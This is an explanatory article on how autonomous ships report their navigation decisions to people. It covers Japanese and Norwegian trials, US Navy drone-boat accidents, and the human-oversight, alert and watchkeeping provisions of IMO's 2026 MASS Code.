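In the night-time meeting described earlier, the officer on such a ship would therefore learn of the turn to starboard and the reason for it. Bureau Veritas's definition requires only that the officer be told of the turn. However, showing the plan on a screen informs the crew only if someone is on the bridge to see it.

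Certification involves two inspections, according to *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026) by NYK, the shipping group whose subsidiary leads the programme. After a ship passes the first, people must be involved in every task the navigation system performs. After it passes the second, it may sail as an autonomous ship with only its own crew on board, and the system's developers no longer have to be there.

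Genbu has a second certificate, the notation AUTO-Nav2(All) from the Japanese classification society ClassNK. The notation identifies ships equipped with an autonomous navigation system that ClassNK has approved (MarineLink, 2026). It does not specify who must be on the bridge while the system runs.

Satoru Kuwahara, the project director, told NYK that the system can run a ship with nobody on board when conditions permit, but his team did not design it to run without human intervention all the time. People would step in when traffic was heavy or the system became unstable. He envisions an unmanned bridge on a ship that still has people aboard. This would be full-automation mode if the system called them only in an emergency.

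His staffing example is less ambitious. A coastal cargo ship of 749 gross tons or more normally has six watchkeepers, working in pairs over three shifts. If the system replaced one person in each pair, the ship would need only three watchkeepers and would still be in supervised mode, because someone would always be on watch. NYK also planned to install a system from the programme on a car carrier due for completion in March 2026, where it would avoid collisions under the crew's supervision.

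Two centres ashore support the Japanese ships, one fixed and one in a trailer. The Nippon.com article *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* reports that on 27 March 2026 the fixed centre supported Genbu in Tokyo and the ferry in the Seto Inland Sea at the same time. This is a ratio of ships to centres, so it can't be compared with Massterly's ratio of ships to engineers. In the trailer, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s First “Mobile Fleet Operation Center” Completed to Provide Remote Navigational Support* (2025), a navigator watches the ship's route and an engineer watches its engines, so even one ship may need two people.

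The centres monitor ships and can also change a ship's course by sending it an updated route, although it is unclear whether an officer on board has to accept the route first. MLIT nevertheless treats the centres' work as support. If the link to shore fails for long enough to create an unacceptable risk, the people on board must be able to do all the necessary deck and engine work themselves.

### Ships with nobody on board

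Reach Remote 1 is a 24-metre vessel that surveys the seabed and inspects offshore gas equipment. It sails with no crew aboard, but SINTEF uses it as an example of remote operation, and the trade publisher Riviera reports that Massterly is responsible for its remote navigation. It is therefore in the same category as Seafar's remotely steered vessels.

From April 2025 a support vessel followed Reach Remote 1 so that people could observe it directly. Later that year the Norwegian Maritime Authority allowed it to sail alone, after what Kongsberg describes as extensive reporting and risk assessments. The owner, Reach Subsea, streams live video, sensor data and operational logs from the vessel to people ashore. This is far more information than supervised mode would require, but somebody controlling the ship from a desk would need it.

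The stream occasionally broke up because seagulls were nesting on the satellite antennas. Kongsberg considers this a minor challenge. But if the connection is lost completely, only the onboard software can control a remotely controlled vessel, so even a ship that humans normally control needs some autonomy.

Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, runs uncrewed boats for coastal surveillance in the Middle East. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026), the company's president of data services writes that a small team ashore oversees several boats at once, monitors their activity and intervenes when required. He doesn't give the ratio of operators to boats, or say whether the boats report each decision or whether operators choose their routes. His statement that uncrewed "doesn't mean unattended" suggests that the boats aren't fully automated,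 but they could be in supervised mode or under something closer to remote control.

The company's larger survey ships carry small crews. Most of the work Haagensen describes moving ashore from these ships is specialist work, such as controlling survey equipment, watching for marine mammals and checking data. Moving this work ashore doesn't show who or what steers the ships.

### What "fully autonomous" means in a headline

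News reports disagree on whether the Olympia Dream Seto, a Japanese passenger ferry that entered service in December 2025, is "fully autonomous". Shippax's *World's first fully autonomous passenger ferry launches commercial service in Japan* uses that phrase in its headline, but Kyodo News' *Passenger ferry in western Japan to run autonomously in world 1st* (2025) reported that the ferry had begun operating "semi-autonomously". Kyodo's word fits better because the crew must read other ships' lights.

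Sponsors have an obvious reason to prefer the stronger phrase, "fully autonomous". In May 2026, The Nippon Foundation's executive director gave a presentation at IMO on the four ships' operations on regular commercial routes, which the foundation calls fully autonomous (The Nippon Foundation, 2026). The foundation's definition of Level 4 makes the phrase defensible by limiting it to certain waters and conditions, but few readers will look up the definition.

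Regulators use the phrase too. In *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026), the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency calls Reach Remote 1 a "fully autonomous vessel" while explaining why it accepted the ship's Norwegian certification. The phrase is less accurate here than in the ferry's headline, because people ashore navigate the vessel. The agency may have meant only that nobody was on board.

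In a photo caption, Maritime Executive credits the Chinese container ship Zhi Fei with the first fully autonomous end-to-end voyage with container cargo. Yara used similar words for a voyage with a supervising crew, so the caption doesn't show who was on Zhi Fei's bridge, who watched from shore or what the system told them. The ship could be in either mode.

### Collisions in the US Navy's tests

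The US Navy wants fleets of drone boats that move in swarms without human command, Reuters reported in August 2025. Two accidents that summer showed what can go wrong when the people nearby don't know what a boat is about to do.

The first happened on 23 June 2025 in a Californian harbour. A support boat was towing a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a five-metre drone speedboat built by BlackSea Technologies, when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. The support boat's captain was thrown into the water, but rescuers recovered him and he declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said the drone had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on.

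Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, which Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints. The crew had put the drone's engine in neutral and switched off its autonomy mode. An operator on the dock then accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on that mode. Once active, the software had to keep the drone 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible on a tow line. That would explain why the drone sped off and swerved from side to side, though not why it later turned back towards the overturned boat. The incident lasted about three minutes.

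The captain had no way to take control of the drone. He probably didn't know that it had changed mode either, since engineers later altered the boats to display their mode prominently. They also added a physical button to block accidental commands. The drone wasn't supposed to be making decisions at that point, so the accident isn't an example of either mode. But it shows that a message about each decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the system has started making decisions.

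In the second accident, off California that July, a drone boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Two competitors, BlackSea and Saronic, had each built one of the boats. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) shows the second boat approaching at high speed.

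The officials evidently knew that the first boat was in trouble. Reuters doesn't report whether the moving boat had detected it, whether anyone was being told what the moving boat decided, or whether anyone could have stopped it in time. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. If so, a supervisor might have received an incomplete account of what the boat was doing, even with every message switched on. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

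Much of what is known about these failures comes from unnamed sources and leaked video. Japan's standard should produce a better record for its commercial ships. The master or owner must report defects in the navigation system even when no accident follows. This includes cases where it stopped working properly within its design limits without prompting the crew to take over, or failed to detect that it had left those limits. MLIT can investigate the reports and publish them where necessary.

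Another failure followed in early 2026. *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026) cites a source briefed on a test in the Middle East that left a GARC inoperable. GARCs were by then patrolling in the conflict with Iran. A Pentagon spokesperson said they had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles, an average of about five knots. He did not say whether people had steered the boats, supervised them or left them to navigate alone.

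## Do international rules require people to be told what the system decides?

No international rule requires an autonomous ship to report every decision its system makes. IMO's MASS Code comes closest. It requires that people be able to understand, check and reverse the system's decisions, and that the ship keep a full record of them. Supervised mode meets these requirements fairly easily, but full-automation mode meets them only if they are read generously. Full-automation mode also conflicts with older rules about who must be on watch and who must keep a look-out.

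### Status, scope and timetable

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. Under its stated principles, the Code is non-mandatory but written so that IMO can make it mandatory later, and it uses "should" where a treaty would use "shall". For now, each flag state (the country where a ship is registered) chooses whether to apply it. If a flag state does, a ship has to meet the Code's provisions to get its certificate.

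The Code covers cargo ships under the first chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) puts the threshold at 500 gross tonnage, and that chapter of SOLAS generally applies only to international voyages. The Code excludes high-speed craft, warships and other government ships in non-commercial service. It applies only where the flag state considers compliance with the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

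Few of the autonomous ships now in service fall within these limits. The Olympia Dream Seto carries passengers, the Norwegian and Japanese cargo ships sail between ports in their own countries, and Reach Remote 1 is almost certainly too small at 24 metres. The Code also excludes the US Navy's drone boats. The resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable, and they can also use it for domestic voyages. Morgan (2026) reports in *IMO Adopts MASS Code* that IMO will consider passenger ships as it gains experience with the voluntary version.

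IMO plans to start writing a mandatory code in 2028, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). It expects to adopt the code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept the earlier dates but accepted that it might have to revisit them.

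In the meantime, IMO wants to collect evidence from ships that use the voluntary Code, in what it calls an experience-building phase. The working group ran out of time in May to discuss how the phase would work, so the committee postponed the matter to its next session. That session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so as of 5 December the committee had not yet decided. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the phase is complete.

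Saudi Arabia proposed including human-automation interaction in the Code, and the committee deferred that proposal to this phase as well. A rule on which decisions a system must report would fit within that topic.

### A code without degrees of autonomy

The adopted Code defines 44 terms, none of them a degree of autonomy, and has no rules for a "degree four" category of ships. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* makes clear that the four degrees belong only to IMO's earlier scoping exercise. Morgan nevertheless writes that the Code "covers four degrees of autonomy", and Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping*, a law firm's article, presents four levels as IMO's scheme "for regulatory purposes".

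The nearest term in the Code is "modes of operation", which distinguishes autonomous from remotely operated functions, with or without people on board. A navigation system would count as autonomous in both supervised and full-automation mode. Like Bureau Veritas, the Code lets a ship change its mode of operation during a voyage, provided the owner has described the procedure and criteria in a document called the concept of operations.

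That document must also identify which functions are autonomous, who or what performs and supervises them, and where. A form attached to the ship's certificate repeats much of this for each phase of the voyage. It has columns for each function's allocation and supervision, but none for what the system reports. The form could therefore be the same whether the system reported every turn to the ship's officers or none of them.

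Even the supervision column may not name a person, because the Code defines an "agent" as a human or software responsible for performing or supervising control actions. One computer can therefore supervise another. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, asks whether a remote operations centre could also run without people. The adopted text makes this hard, because it defines a remote operator as a qualified person and puts a human master in charge of every ship. Still, an owner who writes "supervised" on the form has not necessarily committed to telling a human what the system decides.

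### Being able to check, and being prepared to take over

Under clause II/8.7, on human oversight, the crew members and remote operators responsible for managing the ship's operations should be able to understand the system's outputs, "supervise the system, and verify system-initiated decisions, as appropriate", and intervene or override the system if required.

One can read the clause as a duty to report decisions, because nobody can verify a decision without knowing that the system has made it. An officer who learns of a turn from the next morning's log is too late to do anything about it. On this reading, a ship in full-automation mode would breach the clause whenever nobody was looking at the display.

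The wording supports a looser reading at least as well. The clause describes an ability, and an officer who can check the display has that ability whether or not she uses it. The phrase "as appropriate" implies that some decisions need no checking. Some limit was unavoidable, because nobody could verify every choice a navigation system makes. But it is unclear whether "as appropriate" applies only to verifying decisions or also to supervising the system. If it applies to both, a flag state could accept that some functions need no human supervision.

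The looser reading is probably right, but it leaves the flag state to decide what is appropriate when it approves each ship. It judges this against the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The owner must submit a summary of which tasks people do and which machines do, in enough detail for the flag state to evaluate the operators' workload and the "cognitive support" they receive. One flag state might conclude from this that an operator needs a message about every change of course, while another might accept a chart on a screen.

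The next paragraph of the clause is harder to reconcile with full-automation mode. Its premise is that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations. The people responsible should therefore "always be able and prepared to take over" the system's responsibilities, without risk to the outcome of the task.

Read strictly, "always" and "prepared" exclude the officer asleep in her cabin. She doesn't know where the other ships are, what the system has just done about them, or even that anything is happening. A supervisor who was sent each decision as it was made is much closer to being prepared, if he has read the messages.

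But "prepared" can also mean trained, fit for duty and within reach, like a doctor on call. The end of the same clause supports this reading. It gives the crew or remote operator "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness (an understanding of what is around the ship and what will happen next) and then to assume responsibility. If they were expected to follow events continuously, they would need less time to catch up.

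Taken literally, the phrase "without risk to the outcome" would count against supervised mode too, because no handover is entirely free of risk and even a supervisor who has read every message can take over badly. The phrase therefore doesn't show which of the two readings is correct.

The clause seems to allow a system to notify people only in an emergency, provided the call comes early enough for them to understand the situation and act. If the system wakes the officer five minutes before a possible collision, as in the night-time meeting where the other ship turned the wrong way, it would be difficult to show that this was ample time.

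Friedman argues that the Code's requirement for human oversight seems to contradict its definition of "autonomous", and she doubts that a completely autonomous function is possible in practice under the Code. She worked from an advanced draft, but the adopted text has the same tension. It defines autonomous processes as those designed and verified to determine control actions "without human intervention" under specified conditions.

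The definition and the oversight clause conflict less than they seem to. The definition covers what the system can do without help, and the oversight clause requires that people be able to intervene if they choose. In supervised mode, a ship can turn to starboard on its own while an officer stands ready to intervene. Friedman also relies on the requirement for minimum safe manning, but the adopted Code lets remote operators fill these posts, so the requirement does not by itself put anyone on board. Her doubt is better founded for a function that runs with nobody prepared to take it over, which the Code doesn't appear to allow in any mode.

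### What the system must send, show and record

Clause II/10.7 applies the same ideas to software. Operators should receive accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information, and should be able to verify the system's behaviour "at any time during operations" using timely indicators of task status.

This provision comes closest to requiring reports. The Code uses the word "delivering" for the information, which suggests that the system sends it. However, an indicator that people can consult at any time sounds more like a display than a stream of messages, and a task status could be just a green light showing that collision avoidance is running. The light would look the same whether the ship was holding its course or turning away from another vessel.

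The clause requires that operators be able to check on the system while it is working. This rules out one version of full-automation mode, in which an officer can learn of the ship's turn only from the log.

Two clauses on transparency add less than their titles suggest. Clause II/9.13 is one sentence calling for transparency in the design of systems and their decision-making processes. Clause II/10.4 goes further, calling for software to be transparent and explainable for all decision-making processes throughout its operational life. Its stated aim, though, is for the relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates. Good documentation and training could achieve this, but an officer who knows why the system turns to starboard for ships it meets head-on may still not know that it did so an hour ago.

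The requirements for records are much firmer. Clause II/9.10 requires a ship to store its data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of its operations, including "automated decision-making processes" where applicable. The flag state and marine investigators can ask for the data. Every autonomous ship under the Code must also meet the SOLAS requirements for voyage data recorders, the ship's version of an aircraft's black box. These duties are the same in both modes.

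The Code therefore treats different kinds of information differently:

| Information | Who receives it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A fire, and anything the fire protection system does about it | Crew and remote operators | Reported |
| A need to deviate from the voyage plan | Master | Reported |
| A move into a fallback state | Crew and remote operators | Reported |
| The status of the software's tasks | Crew and remote operators | Available at any time |
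| What the navigation system has observed, and its analysis | Not specified | Available "as necessary" |
| Automated decisions | Flag state and investigators, on request | Recorded for at least 30 days |

The entry on fire is the most useful one for interpreting the rest. Under it, people should "be made aware of" any actions taken by fire protection systems, which describes supervised mode without using that term. The drafters evidently knew how to require a system to report what it does, but for navigation they wrote only that the system should have a means of making its information and analysis accessible. This contrast is the best evidence in the text that a system may change course without telling people. It isn't conclusive, because the two chapters may have had different drafters who never compared their wording.

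### The master must approve the voyage plan

The Code goes beyond both modes for voyage plans, which set out the route from port to port, by requiring the system to wait for approval. Under clause III/16.4.1, an autonomous navigation system should not be able to use the plan it has been given, or any modification of it, until the master has verified and approved it. If the system draws up the plan itself, it must present the plan in a form that allows the master to approve it.

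In Bureau Veritas's terms, this is A2, the degree at which the system decides but a human confirms. A ship could cross an ocean in full-automation mode and still need the master's agreement before it left and before the system changed the plan on the way, for example to pass south of a storm instead of north. A master who expected calls only in emergencies would have to take some at other times too.

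To avoid another ship, however, the system can alter course or speed without approval, as long as it acts in good time, follows the collision regulations and does not create another intolerable risk. It must still alert the master if it has to deviate from the voyage plan. This requirement could bring back one of the messages that full-automation mode leaves out.

Whether the ship must alert the master depends on how far it may go from the planned route. In the night-time meeting, the ship was one nautical mile to the side of its original track when it passed the other vessel. If the plan allowed a deviation of half a mile, the ship would presumably have to alert the master, but if it allowed two miles, the whole manoeuvre would fall within the plan and the master could stay asleep. The Code doesn't set a distance, but refers to IMO's guidance on voyage planning for the factors that determine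 these limits.

An owner may be able to avoid some of these provisions. The approval and the alert are both "expected performances", which describe how a ship can meet the Code's broader functional requirements. A flag state can also agree to waive whole chapters in this part of the Code, depending on how the ship will operate.

### The master and the watch

Under clause II/14.2, the master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times and in every mode. A ship may have several masters during a voyage, but only one at a time. The master may work from a remote operations centre if nobody is on board, but should be on board if anyone else is. The Code doesn't expressly prevent one person from being master of several ships at once.

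In full-automation mode, the master is therefore responsible for turns that nobody has told him about. The master of a conventional ship is also responsible while asleep, and doesn't hear about every course change the officer on watch makes. But a qualified person on the bridge knows about each of those changes, and in full-automation mode there may be no such person.

Morgan describes the master's ability to intervene as "a hard condition, not a general aspiration". The provision is among the Code's clearer ones, but like the others it is a "should" in a voluntary code. A master can also be able to intervene without knowing when to do so.

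Clause II/14.3 requires an "appropriate and effective" watch. Remote operators may keep it from ashore or share it with the crew, and whoever designs their duties should make sure they maintain "operational attentiveness". This clause is harder to reconcile with full-automation mode than the oversight clause is. Bureau Veritas holds that a system at A4 needs no supervision, but it is hard to see how a watch could be effective, or anyone attentive, if nobody is watching. A person on duty with a live display would most naturally satisfy the clause, whether or not they receive a message about each decision. The Code therefore gives a stronger basis for requiring a watchkeeper than for requiring messages.

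The STCW Convention, the treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, is another obstacle for the officer asleep in her cabin. It requires the officer in charge of a navigational watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom, and a cabin several decks below does not clearly qualify. The Convention is mandatory, and the MASS Code only supplements it.

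Under the MASS Code, a flag state may treat a remote operations centre as a location directly associated with the bridge, so an operator hundreds of miles away can meet this requirement. The provision was contentious. One delegation told the committee that there was too little experience of such centres to decide the question, and that the new wording should not change existing bridge watchkeeping requirements. The working group kept the provision, according to IMO.

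There is no matching provision for a cabin, so an uncrewed ship with an operator on watch ashore has a clearer route to approval than a crewed ship whose officers want to leave the bridge empty at night, even though its crew are a few minutes' walk from the controls. The crewed ship's owner would have to persuade its flag state to allow a departure from the ordinary watchkeeping rules. The form attached to the MASS certificate has a section for listing such authorised deviations.

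### Can sensors keep a look-out?

The international collision regulations (COLREG) are a treaty in force, so the voluntary MASS Code cannot relax them, and it requires ships to comply with them. Rule 5, the most awkward of the regulations for an autonomous ship, requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing", and by all other available means appropriate in the circumstances, so as to make a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision.

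People have long disputed whether a ship can keep a proper look-out with sensors alone. Supporters of the idea point out that the rule places the duty on the vessel and doesn't mention a person. They also argue that the rule's purpose is a full appraisal of the risk, and that a system combining cameras, microphones and radar might make a better one than a tired officer, particularly in the dark. Radar was already among the "available means" when IMO adopted the regulations in 1972, so they have always allowed for electronic sensing.

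Their opponents rely on the same words. Sight and hearing are human senses, and the rule lists them separately from the other available means, which suggests that radar adds to the human look-out and does not replace it. The opponents can also argue that an appraisal calls for judgement. An experienced look-out who sees a fishing boat behaving oddly may guess that its skipper is busy with the nets, which a camera does not measure.

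The argument from purpose is more persuasive in the long term, because the regulations exist to prevent collisions. But it only helps a ship whose sensors can do everything a human look-out does, and The Maritime Executive reported that most systems can't yet evaluate sound signals. A ship that can't recognise another vessel's fog signal is not keeping a look-out by hearing under any interpretation of the rules.

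A remote operator can see through the ship's cameras and hear through its microphones, so a human is still using sight and hearing, only from further away. This works as long as the cameras show enough, the link holds, and she is watching. An operator who waits for an emergency call meets none of the rule's requirements herself, so a ship in full-automation mode complies only if sensors alone are accepted as sufficient.

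Supervised mode doesn't solve the problem by itself either. A supervisor who reads "turning 30 degrees to starboard" learns what the system has decided, but not what is around the ship. If the system has missed an unlit fishing boat, it makes no decision about the boat and sends no message, and a supervisor who relies on the messages will miss it too. To keep a look-out, the supervisor has to look at the sea or at a live picture of it.

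## When must the system call a human?

In full-automation mode, the system informs people only in an emergency, so what counts as an emergency determines when it must call a human. IMO's MASS Code doesn't define the term. It sets out a series of states a ship can pass through as things go wrong and calls for alerts at several of them. Most of these alerts come well before anything a sailor would call an emergency.

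### From a failing radar to a contingency plan

Two sets of limits determine which state a ship is in. The operational design domain is the range of conditions in which a single system, such as a radar, works as intended. It covers conditions outside the ship, such as wind and waves, and inside it, such as a failed component. The operational envelope describes what the ship as a whole can do safely, in what weather and traffic, and how people and systems divide the work. A template in the Code suggests limits on wind, visibility, water depth, daylight, and the number of other ships within six nautical miles.

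The design domain comes from the car industry. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021) argued in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* that it was too narrow for ships because it leaves out what humans are responsible for. Their envelope adds these responsibilities and the condition of the ship's equipment, since a ship that has lost a sensor can't do everything it could before. They wanted to leave out geography so that an owner could move an approved ship to new waters without paying for a new approval. IMO's envelope includes human responsibilities and equipment condition but keeps the geographic area.

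Suppose a cargo ship has two radars. Its envelope allows it to navigate by itself with only one if visibility is at least two nautical miles. The officer is asleep in her cabin.

| Time | What happens | State of the ship | Alert the Code calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | One radar deteriorates until it no longer detects small vessels reliably | Degraded state: the radar is outside its design domain, but the ship is inside its envelope | A critical system has left its design domain; the ship has lost redundancy |
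| 02:30 | Fog cuts visibility to one mile | Fallback state: the ship has left its envelope and slows almost to a stop | The ship needs to enter a fallback state, and then has entered it |
| 02:50 | The second radar fails, and the water is too deep to anchor | Unsafe state: the ship is outside its envelope and has no fallback state left, so a contingency plan begins | The ship cannot enter a fallback state |

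The Code defines normal operation as operation within the envelope, so a ship with a broken radar is operating normally between 01:00 and 02:30. If the system called the officer only when normal operation ended, she would sleep for another hour and a half. The Code's alerts would reach her at 01:00, when she could still check the forecast and decide to stay on the bridge.

The owner must define in advance how the ship enters a fallback state and recovers from it, and must be able to test both. The fallback response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea, and being in the state should not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need several independent fallback states. The Code doesn't list any, but slowing down, holding position and anchoring are obvious candidates. None of them is safe everywhere, since a ship that stops in a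 busy traffic lane becomes an obstacle to others.

The term "fallback state" is not used entirely consistently. In clause II/9.6.2, on redundancy, it means carrying on at a reduced level of performance. Under clause II/8.3.3, that would be a degraded state if the ship was still within its envelope. Under II/9.6.2, the ship in the example might therefore already have been in a fallback state at 01:00. The difference matters because a ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state and while it remains in one. Clause II/8.3.3 is the better guide because it deals directly with how the two states are related.

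Owners also have some influence over when the system calls a human, because they propose the limits of the envelope, which should cover all reasonably foreseeable degraded states. If the owner can convince the flag state that the ship is safe on one radar in any visibility, the fog at 02:30 does not put the ship into its fallback state. A wider envelope therefore means fewer calls, which is justified only if the risk assessment did not overstate what the ship can do.

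### What the Code says people should hear about

Clause II/13.4.1 gives five examples of alerts for autonomous and remotely operated ships, in addition to those on conventional ones:

- The ship enters a fallback state, or the system recognises that it needs to.
- The ship leaves its envelope and cannot enter a fallback state.
- Equipment fails in a way that affects the ship's autonomous or remote functions or significantly increases the risk, for instance by removing a backup.
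- A critical system leaves its design domain or is about to.
- Something goes wrong at the remote operations centre, such as a failure of power, software or communications.

Other chapters add more alerts, including one to the master about deviating from the voyage plan (III/16.4.4). The system that monitors the ship's stability should raise alerts for failures it detects or can predict, and for rolling or pitching beyond set limits.

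Only the second of the five examples is clearly an emergency. Losing a backup calls for caution, and a ship that has entered a properly designed fallback state is safe for the time being. An owner who took "only in an emergency" literally would therefore tell people less than the Code recommends.

A defender of full-automation mode could reply that these alerts mostly report the ship's condition, while Bureau Veritas's distinction concerns the system's decisions. On that reading, a ship could send every alert on the list without reporting its turns. This is probably the most workable way to combine the two documents, though it stretches Bureau Veritas's wording. The alert about the voyage plan fits this reading least well because it concerns where the system has decided to go.

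The Code also provides that the master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system "at all times". It makes no exception for minor alerts or a sleeping master. A display in the master's cabin might satisfy this provision without waking anyone, so the owner still has to decide which alerts make a noise.

### What counts as an emergency alarm?

For the ranking of alerts, the MASS Code refers to an older standard for ships' bridges, IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010). It has four ranks:

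| Rank | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to human life, or to the ship and its machinery, so someone must act immediately | Fire alarm |
| Alarm | A condition that needs immediate attention and action to avoid a hazardous situation | Steering gear failure |
| Warning | A condition that is not immediately hazardous but may become so | One of two radars fails |
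| Caution | A condition that needs more than ordinary attention | One of three position sensors fails |

The radar example is an illustration, since the standard doesn't rank that failure. The emergency alarms listed in IMO's *Code on alerts and indicators, 2009* (2009) are the general emergency alarm, the fire alarm, the main alarm for water entering a hold, and alerts about immediate danger to people, such as a watertight door about to close on them. Special types of ship may have others.

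Danger of collision is not on this list, although an imminent collision would fit the definition of an emergency alarm, which is immediate danger to the ship. Navigation alarms appear one rank lower, together with failures of the steering gear and of automatic control systems. If a designer took "emergency" in Bureau Veritas's definition to mean an IMO emergency alarm, the system would wake the officer for a fire but not for an imminent collision. The safest course for an owner is to specify in writing which alerts will call a human, rather than rely on the word "emergency".

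The two IMO documents also define warnings differently. Under the bridge standard, a warning requires "immediate attention for precautionary reasons", while under the alerts code it describes a condition "requiring no immediate attention or action". An officer already on the bridge will glance at the screen either way, but the difference determines whether a failing radar wakes an officer asleep below. The MASS Code refers to the bridge standard for its basic principles, which favours waking her.

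If someone silences an alarm without acknowledging it, the sound normally starts again after 30 seconds. An unacknowledged warning must repeat, or become an alarm, within five minutes. In the night-time meeting described earlier, the two ships came two nautical miles closer every five minutes, so they could lose all the room left for a turn while a single warning went unanswered.

Repeating an alert also achieves little if it sounds in the wrong place. Under the bridge standard, a collision alert should sound only at the workstation that produced it, because the officer needs the information on that screen to judge the danger. This works well when somebody is on the bridge, but if all the officers are below, the alarm would sound in an empty room. The MASS Code keeps the principle that a sound should guide people to the right workstation, but it also provides that the master should always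 receive alerts, which gives owners a reason to extend the alarm to wherever the master is. The Code is more explicit about fire. If nobody acknowledges the first alarm, a second should sound throughout the ship.

IMO wrote the bridge standard for people in one room, and the MASS Code now also applies its principles to remote operations centres. For conventional ships, Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards* reports that IMO is considering whether the bridge standard could include a new standard for engine-room alarms. The marine engineers' institute IMarEST wants a separate standard because bridge and engine-room teams have different needs.

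### One alert for one situation

Under both the bridge standard and the MASS Code, each situation that needs attention should trigger no more than one alert, if practicable. This takes some design work. At 01:00, the failing radar could set off a radar fault alert, a loss-of-redundancy alert, a design-domain alert and perhaps a warning from the tracking software that it had lost several small vessels, all because of the same problem. The officer needs one message that identifies the radar, explains what the ship can no longer do and proposes a response.

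The standard allows a system to combine several alerts into one only if they have the same rank. Alerts that IMO requires on the bridge must also be of the same kind to be combined. An officer normally cannot acknowledge a combined alert as a whole. These restrictions keep a serious alarm from being hidden among minor ones, but they also result in more messages.

By 02:30 the fog has changed the situation, which justifies a second alert even though the officer has acknowledged the first. The rule limits only duplicate alerts about the same situation.

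It also does not restrict the routine messages of supervised mode. IMO defines alerts as announcements of abnormal situations that require attention, and an ordinary turn to starboard is not abnormal. The four messages in the meeting at night would therefore be information rather than alerts, and a designer should make them look and sound different from a call for help.

### A call before the emergency

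Ranks sort alerts by how urgent the situation is now, whereas Rødseth and colleagues start from the time available. They define the response deadline as the minimum time for which the automation can keep operating safely, and the maximum response time as the longest the operator could need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. Operation is safe only if the response deadline is longer than the maximum response time, so the system must be able to calculate the deadline and call the operator in time.

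They give rough figures of 20 minutes for a crew who are asleep and one minute for a crew who are awake but doing something else. Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each will together cover eight nautical miles in 20 minutes. In the earlier example, the system identified the head-on meeting only when the ships were six miles apart. If it could not safely handle a wrong turn by the other ship, it would have had to wake the officer before it knew that the ships were meeting head-on.

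The system has to call a human early, on weak evidence, unless the owner keeps an officer awake, which shortens the response time, or builds the system to handle the other ship's mistakes unaided, which extends the deadline. Most of these early calls will turn out to be unnecessary.

### Why most emergency calls would be false

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 encounters with another ship becomes an emergency, and that the system's detector calls a human for 99% of emergencies but also for 1% of ordinary encounters. In 100,000 encounters, there are 100 emergencies and 99,900 ordinary encounters. The detector calls a human for 99 of the emergencies and 999 of the ordinary encounters, so about 1 in 11 of its 1,098 calls is for an emergency.

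The detector is accurate on each kind of encounter, but there are so many more ordinary ones that even 1% of them outnumber the emergencies ten to one. In general, the share of calls that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of encounters that are emergencies, *s* is the share of emergencies the detector catches, and *f* is the share of ordinary encounters on which it fires. For half the calls to be real when emergencies are rare, *f* has to be about as small as *p*. Here, the detector could fire on only about 1 ordinary encounter in 1,000.

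Designers can get fewer false calls by setting a stricter threshold, so that the system needs stronger evidence before it calls. A stricter threshold also misses more emergencies. The figures below are invented, but any imperfect detector faces a trade-off of this kind:

| Threshold, per 100,000 encounters | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False calls | Share of calls that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
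| Loose: catches 99%, fires on 1% of ordinary encounters | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Stricter: catches 90%, fires on 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| Strictest: catches 70%, fires on 0.01% | 70 | 30 | 10 | 88% |

Moving from the loose threshold to the stricter one avoids 899 false calls but misses nine more emergencies, which is about 100 false calls avoided for each additional missed emergency. Moving from there to the strictest threshold is a much worse trade-off, because it avoids only 90 more false calls and misses 20 more emergencies, or fewer than five false calls avoided for each. A missed emergency can end in a collision, so an owner would need a very good reason to choose the strictest threshold, even though its calls are the most believable.

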